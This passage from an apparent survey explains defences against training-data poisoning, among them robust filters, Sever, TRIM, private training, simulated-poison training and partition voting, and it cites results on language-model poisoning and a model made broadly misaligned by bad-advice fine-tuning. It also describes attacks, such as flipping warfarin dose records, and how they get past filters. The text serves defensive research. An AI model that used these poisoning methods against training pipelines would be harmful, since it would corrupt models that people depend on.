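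This removed a significant part of the effect. The difference between students trained on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tenths of the tokens was 25% to 130% of the full effect of training. Deleting whole examples was less reliable, and for three of the nine combinations the scores made no detectable difference. Weckbecker and colleagues suggest the influence lies in a few tokens scattered over many examples, so averaging the scores within an example hides part of it. Their method also needs questions that elicit the trait and a model that has already acquired it, so the defender has to know which trait to look for.

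*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports another possible signal. When researchers gave the teacher its trait by directly altering its internal activations, the gradients of the teacher's data correlated with that alteration.

Attribution can help with openly harmful data too. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on bad career advice, which then gave harmful answers to 45% of questions on other subjects. Removing the most influential 20% of examples lowered this to 40%. Removing 20% at random hardly changed it, and removing the examples that a safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference. Paulo and colleagues also cite Xiao and Aranguri, who reduced misaligned behaviour by filtering realistic training data.

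Which check can work depends on how the trait reaches the student. Madl excluded a company's name from the training loss, but the student's probability of producing the excluded name still rose to 0.40 on average because it learned the preference from related words. A scan of the finished model can find this kind of trait, and editing the model's output layer can remove it. None of the four audits Madl tried detected a tendency to agree with users' false statements.

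## What protects a model when bad points cannot be picked out?

A defender who can't identify the poisoned points can still limit how much a small number of them can change the model. Some methods have proofs that cover every attack up to a stated size, while others have only withstood the attacks that researchers tried.

### Removing variance instead of outliers

As the Gaussian example showed, a small amount of poison can shift a class average a long way only by inflating the variance in some direction. Robust estimators use this fact. A basic version works on one class at a time:

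1. Find the direction in which the points vary most.
2. Stop if the variance in that direction is no larger than clean data could produce.
3. Otherwise, score each point by its squared displacement from the average along that direction.
4. Pick a random threshold between zero and the highest score, delete every point at or above it, and start again.

The filter deletes each point with probability proportional to its score, so if the poison accounts for more than half of the total score, the filter deletes more poisoned points than clean ones on average. In the Gaussian example with 10,000 features, each poisoned point scores about 9,400 and the average clean point about 9.5. The first round deletes all the poison and about one clean point in a thousand.

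Subtler poison may survive, but the stopping rule limits the damage it can do. As noted earlier, poison that shifts the average by $\delta$ adds at least $\delta^2/\varepsilon$ to the variance. Suppose clean data have a variance of 1 in every direction and the filter stops when no direction exceeds 2. Then, roughly,

$$\frac{\delta^2}{\varepsilon} \le 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \le \sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

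Under the variance rule, 3% poison can shift the average by at most about 0.17, regardless of the number of features, $d$. The classifier's error would then be at most about 16.2%, compared with 37% with a sphere filter. The sphere filter limits each point's distance from the centre, and that limit has to grow with $\sqrt d$ to let clean data through. The variance rule instead limits the points' combined effect along any one direction.

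The number of features still affects how much data the defender needs. With only as many points as features, the highest variance in clean Gaussian data can reach about 4 by chance, so a filter with a threshold of 2 would delete clean points.

### Applying the idea to gradients

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, extend this approach from averages to trained models. They reason that poison can strongly affect a model only if its gradients are large and point in a shared direction. Their method, Sever, takes these steps:

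1. Train the model on all the data.
2. Calculate each point's gradient $g_i$ at the trained weights and subtract the average gradient $\bar g$.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which these gradients vary most (the top singular vector).
4. Score each point by $\tau_i = \big((g_i - \bar g)^\top v\big)^2$.
5. Delete the highest-scoring points, retrain and repeat.

Spectral signatures apply a similar score to a network's features. Sever uses gradients because the model is at an optimum when the average gradient is zero. A defender who can estimate the clean data's average gradient despite the poison can tell whether the weights are close to an optimum for that data.

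Sever's guarantee holds even if an attacker inspects all the data and replaces any fraction $\varepsilon$ of it. It requires that, for every permitted set of weights, the good points' gradients have a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction and an average within $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the true one. With probability at least 9/10, Sever then returns weights at which the true average gradient is at most of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, apart from any error in the training itself. The number of features doesn't appear in this limit, but the amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to that number.

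A small gradient means the loss is close to its minimum if the loss is convex, but a neural network can settle at poor weights where the gradient is also small. Even for the hinge loss, which is convex, the proven limit on the extra loss is of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, under further assumptions about the data. With 1% of the data poisoned, that is 0.32 before multiplying by an unspecified constant, so we can learn little from the theorem about a real spam filter's error rate.

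Diakonikolas and colleagues tested the Sever defence on the Enron dataset, using the attack method of Koh and colleagues with 96 different settings. They judged each defence on the settings that hurt it most. Without poison, the SVM's error was 3%. With 1% poison, it was 7.34% with Sever and between 13.43% and 20.48% with the alternatives, which included distance and loss filters.

With 3% poison and two rounds of deletion, Sever kept the error at or below 7% in 42 of 48 attacks, but its worst error rose to 13.53%. The cause was poison that the model classified correctly at first. Such points can have no hinge loss and therefore no gradient, so Sever misses them until it deletes other poison and the boundary moves. A third round of deletion brought the error in the other six attacks down to 7.4% or less.

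In these tests, the researchers set the number of deletions using the true poison fraction, which a real defender wouldn't know. They also added the third round after seeing which attacks got through two, and an attacker who expected three rounds might hide some of the poison better. The attacks on Enron were the most damaging of a fixed collection, and none was designed with Sever's score in mind.

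Sever also protected a regression model that predicted the activity of drug molecules, even when the researchers tuned their attack against it. It protects neural networks less well. In tests by Lu and colleagues, it prevented only about a quarter of the damage from the Gradient Canceling attack.

The main assumption can also fail, because clean data often have a few directions of very high variance, which make $\sigma$ large and the guarantee weak. Diakonikolas and colleagues identify this as a problem for future work.

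### Trimming the worst-fitting points

Regression models, which predict a number instead of a class, have a simpler defence called TRIM, introduced in *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018). It looks for the subset of the data that a model can fit best:

$$\min_{\theta,\; I}\;\sum_{i \in I} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |I| = \frac{N}{1+\hat\varepsilon}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of points and $\hat\varepsilon$ is the defender's guess at the poison fraction. TRIM starts by fitting a model to a random subset of the required size. It then keeps the points with the smallest errors, refits the model to them, and repeats until the subset stops changing. An ordinary loss filter scores points once, with a model trained on all the poison, but TRIM rescores them after each refit, so poison it has dropped no longer affects the scores.

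In the original tests, TRIM kept the mean squared error within 1% of the unpoisoned model's for every attack, model and data set. RONI and established robust methods, such as Huber regression, did much worse.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) points out that those tests gave TRIM the true poison fraction. If a defender has to guess the fraction and guesses too low, some poison stays in. If the guess is too high, TRIM deletes clean data that the model needs, and the error rises again.

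They also present a simple attack, Flip, which needs no knowledge of the model. The attacker takes real records from a similar data set, picks those whose values lie nearest one end of the permitted range, and moves the values to the other end. For example, a patient who needs a very low dose of a drug is recorded as needing the highest. Across 26 data sets, adding 4% of such records roughly doubled the mean squared error of most models.

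One of those data sets concerns warfarin, a blood thinner that causes bleeding if the dose is too high and allows clotting if it is too low. Fifty-nine contributors supplied the records, an average of 1.7% each. Adding 2% poison raised the typical model's average error from 8.49 to 11.07 and cut the number of patients with an acceptable predicted dose by 21%. Huber regression, which limits the influence of large errors, was barely affected, so it can withstand some cruder attacks even though it failed against the optimised ones in the TRIM paper.

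Müller and colleagues' version of TRIM, iTrim, avoids guessing the poison fraction by running TRIM with several values of $\hat\varepsilon$ and tracking the training loss. The loss falls steeply while poison remains and then levels off, and iTrim stops at that bend. On the poisoned warfarin data, this returned the typical error to 8.51. The bend is sharp because the flipped records fit so badly. An attacker who expected iTrim could try poison with a range of milder errors, which might make the bend less sharp, but the researchers didn't test this.

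### Counting mistakes instead of measuring them

A linear classifier would need no filter if the defender could train it to make the fewest mistakes (that is, to minimize the 0–1 loss), because each poisoned point would then count as at most one mistake, however far away it was.

Let $e(\theta)$ be the share of the $n$ clean training points that a model gets wrong, $\hat\theta$ the model with the fewest mistakes on the poisoned data, and $\theta^*$ the best model for the clean data. Since $\hat\theta$ makes no more mistakes in total than $\theta^*$ does,

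$$n\,e(\hat\theta) \;\le\; n\,e(\hat\theta) + (\text{mistakes of } \hat\theta \text{ on poison}) \;\le\; n\,e(\theta^*) + \varepsilon n$$

The error on clean data therefore rises by at most $\varepsilon$. This limit equals $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the poison's share of the whole training set. With 3% poison, the clean training error could rise by at most 3 percentage points, whereas the strongest attack on the Enron SVM raised its test error by about 21 points.

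The SVM is so much easier to damage because the hinge loss has no upper limit. In the earlier Gaussian example, 3% poison placed 40 units from the centre of the data, on the wrong side, reversed the model. A defender who counted mistakes instead of using the hinge loss would keep the correct model, because for every 100 clean points it makes 15.9 mistakes on clean data and 3 on the poison, while the reversed model makes 84.1 on clean data.

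Developers don't train this way because finding the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Gradient descent doesn't help, because a small change to the weights usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. The hinge loss is a convex substitute that computers can minimise, but it puts no limit on the penalty for a distant point. The 0–1 bound also wouldn't protect any particular input, since the extra mistakes could include the one the attacker wants.

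Deleting the right points before training an SVM is hard for a similar reason. Ding and colleagues study a defender who may delete $z$ points and wants the remaining ones to have the widest possible margin. Trying every choice is impractical because there are about $10^{57}$ ways to delete 30 points from 1,000. They prove that the problem is NP-complete even when all the points belong to one class and the boundary only has to separate them from the origin.

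The proof turns 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a set of points. Each true-or-false variable becomes a pair of points on opposite sides of the origin. No flat boundary can separate both from the origin, so the defender has to delete one point from each pair, which amounts to setting that variable to true or false. Each condition in the puzzle becomes another point, which fits behind the boundary only if the choices satisfy that condition. The widest margin reaches a known value exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast way to find the best deletions would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

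Unless P = NP, the result also rules out any method that gets as close as desired to the widest margin in time polynomial in the size of the data and the required precision. It does not rule out cruder approximations, or efficient methods for data that are easier than the worst case. Sever avoids the difficulty by assuming that clean gradients have limited variance. TRIM does not assume this, and it may return a subset that is only locally best.

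### Clipping gradients and adding noise

For deep networks, a defender can limit each example's influence during training. Differentially private training, developed to stop models revealing their training data, does this in two ways. It shortens any gradient longer than a chosen length $C$, then adds random noise to the total. For a batch of $B$ examples, the network moves against

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\Big(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|_2}\Big) + z\Big], \qquad z \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2C^2 I)$$

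where $\sigma$ now sets the amount of noise.

With enough noise, this gives a guarantee against any attacker. In the simplest form of differential privacy, adding or removing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\kappa}$, so $k$ examples multiply it by at most $e^{k\kappa}$. Suppose $\kappa = 0.1$ and a network trained on clean data has a 1% chance of misclassifying the target. Ten poisoned examples can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. With a hundred, the factor is about 22,000, which puts the upper limit above 100% and makes the guarantee useless.

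In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) tested whether clipping gradients and adding noise could help at settings too weak to give meaningful privacy. They call the general approach gradient shaping. It worked well against a single feature-collision poison. When a developer retrains an existing network, the network already fits the clean examples, so their gradients are small and the poison's gradient stands out. In one case, the poison's gradient was on average 7.5 times as long as a clean one, and clipping and noise reduced the ratio to 1.1.

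On a data set of shopping records, clipping cut the success rate of these single-poison attacks from 47% to 9%, and the model lost less than 10% of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clipping and noise together cut the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the network lost 15% of its original accuracy.

Several poisons together can overcome clipping because their shortened gradients still add up. On the shopping records, attackers who could add more poison succeeded at least 94% of the time at every clipping length, though the average number of poisons they needed rose from about 1 to 5. Adding enough noise to reduce their success rate to 7% also cut the model's accuracy by three quarters.

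Clipping didn't help against Steinhardt and colleagues' attack either. With 40% poison, a linear model lost 18% of its accuracy without clipping and as much as 22% with it. Nearly all the poison consisted of copies of one image, so the model learned to fit that image first. The attack is a fair test of a defence meant to replace outlier filters, because it relies on the same concentration of poison that defeats them, though Hong and colleagues call it unrealistic.

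Gradient matching is also hard to stop with private training, because the attack spreads its influence over hundreds of images. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues found that private training could cut the attack's success on CIFAR-10 below 15% only by losing more than 20% of validation accuracy. They expect a larger loss on ImageNet, where private training is harder.

### Training against simulated poison

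Private training protects against every kind of change to the data, which is part of why it reduces accuracy so much. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) instead prepare a network for the kind of changes that poisoners make. They adapt adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images so that it resists similar alterations at test time.

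For every batch, the defender takes these steps:

1. Split the images at random into pretend poisons (usually about 75%) and pretend targets.
2. Pick a wrong label for the targets, using the label most common among the pretend poisons.
3. Run a short poisoning attack, usually five steps of gradient matching, that alters the pretend poisons to push the targets towards that label.
4. Train the network on the altered poisons and the unaltered targets, keeping everyone's original labels.

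The defender takes only five steps to the attacker's 250, but it attacks the network's actual weights, while a real attacker has to use a substitute. The defender doesn't need to find the real poison or have any data known to be clean.

The researchers tested the defence against attackers who knew about it. The best response they found was to train a substitute network with the same defence and settings, then make poison for that network. Even then, on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the defence cut the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to 0% and that of MetaPoison from 70% to 10%.

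Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so a result of zero is consistent with a true success rate as high as about 14%. There is no proof that a better attack doesn't exist, and the defender has to choose in advance how much each pixel may change.

The table shows results for bullseye polytope with 500 poisons when the developer retrained only the last layer. The filters were given the exact number of poisons, which is an unrealistic advantage.

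| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% | 8 |
| Spectral signatures | 0% | 92.1% | 9 |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 91.3% | 7 |
| Deep k-NN | 75% | 91.9% | 209 |
| Private training, most noise tested | 85% | 69.8% | 8 |
| Ordinary adversarial training, pixel limit 8 | 5% | 77.8% | 42 |
| Simulated poison, 50% of each batch | 70% | 89.8% | 35 |
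| Simulated poison, 75% of each batch | 10% | 88.6% | 40 |

Two filters did better here than simulated poison and barely lowered accuracy. They work well against this attack because it has to place so many poisons near the target in feature space. The case for simulated poison is stronger against gradient matching, whose poisons have ordinary features.

Plots of the defended network's features suggest why the method works. The network gave poisoned images near the target the same label as the target, despite their training labels, in effect treating them as mislabelled. Much of this resistance came from the earlier layers. When the developer trained the original network with the defence but then retrained its last layer normally, the bullseye polytope attack succeeded in only 20% of trials.

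### Strong augmentation

Some defences that need less computation are special cases of the same procedure. Borgnia and colleagues proposed in 2020 that strong data augmentation could protect against poisoning. One form, mixup, blends pairs of training images, which is equivalent to training against an attacker who overlays a faint copy of the target on the poison. Another, cutout, covers part of each image with a grey patch, which corresponds to a very simple patch attack.

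Geiping and colleagues tested the idea on backdoors by adding a 4-by-4-pixel trigger patch to 5% of CIFAR-10's training images. CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another, did best overall. It lowered the attack's success rate from 70% to 26% with a noisy checkerboard as the trigger and from 80% to 26% with a small logo. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point at most, and training took no longer. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and deep k-NN gave little or no protection against either trigger.

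How well augmentation protects a model depends on the type. Pasting in random noise worked well against the checkerboard attack but left the logo attack with a 66% success rate. Mild augmentation, such as cropping and flipping, is even weaker, because an attacker using gradient matching can account for it. Like simulated poison, augmentation offers no guarantee of protection.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

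Voting comes with a guarantee, and it works for neural networks. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into $k$ parts that don't overlap, trains a separate network on each, and lets the networks vote on every test image. A fixed rule assigns each training example to a part using only the example's contents, such as the sum of its pixel values, so adding an example can't move any other example to a different part.

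Each added or removed example changes one part of the training data, and so at most one vote. Suppose 50 networks classify a photograph of a frog, and 30 vote "frog", 12 vote "ship" and the rest are split among other classes. One added poison can at most turn a "frog" vote into a "ship" vote, which narrows the gap by two. After nine poisons the vote could be tied at 21 to 21. Ties go to the class that comes first in a fixed list, and "frog" comes before "ship", so the prediction would still be "frog", but a tenth poison could change it.

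In general, if class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, no attack that adds or removes up to

$$\bar\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb 1[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

examples can change the prediction. The term $\mathbb 1[c' < c]$ is 1 if the rival class would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With "cat", which comes before "frog", in second place, the same vote would be safe against only eight poisons.

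The guarantee holds for any poison, including examples that look normal, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. It needs no assumption about how the clean data are distributed. It applies to each prediction separately, whereas the certificate of Steinhardt and colleagues limits only the average loss. The training has to be exactly repeatable, so the defender fixes the order of the data and the random starting weights. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection extends to backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained only on clean data.

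The drawback is that each network trains on only a small part of the data. In the next table, the certified number is the size of the largest attack under which at least half of the test images are guaranteed to remain correctly classified.

| Data set | Number of parts | Certified additions or removals | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
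| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% |

More parts allow larger gaps in the vote, but they also make each network less accurate, which can shrink the gaps. With 50 parts, a single CIFAR-10 network was right only 56% of the time. Voting raised accuracy to 70%, but ordinary networks get well over 90%.

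Nine examples are only 0.018% of CIFAR-10's training set. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, since it removes one example and adds another, perhaps in a different part. The guarantee for nine changes therefore covers only four altered images, far short of the 500 that gradient matching usually needs. The vote might still withstand such an attack, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

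The guarantee is much larger if the attacker can change only labels. The defender can then learn features from all the images without their labels, and use the separate parts only to learn which features go with which label. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 parts with about 50 labels each gave 89% accuracy and a certified limit of 392 changed labels. This version assumes the images are trustworthy, so it offers no guarantee against clean-label poison.

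*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets better guarantees from the same data by letting each example contribute to several networks in a structured way, so each network has more to learn from. Bagging, which trains each network on a random sample, gives guarantees that hold only with a certain probability.

The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least $m$ clean examples to make an accurate prediction, no defence can tolerate more than about $N/m$ poisoned examples in a training set of $N$. For example, CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so if an accurate prediction needed 1,000 of them, the limit would be about 50 poisons. If the conjecture is true, voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. A defender would then gain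 more from models that learn from fewer examples than from a better way of combining their votes.
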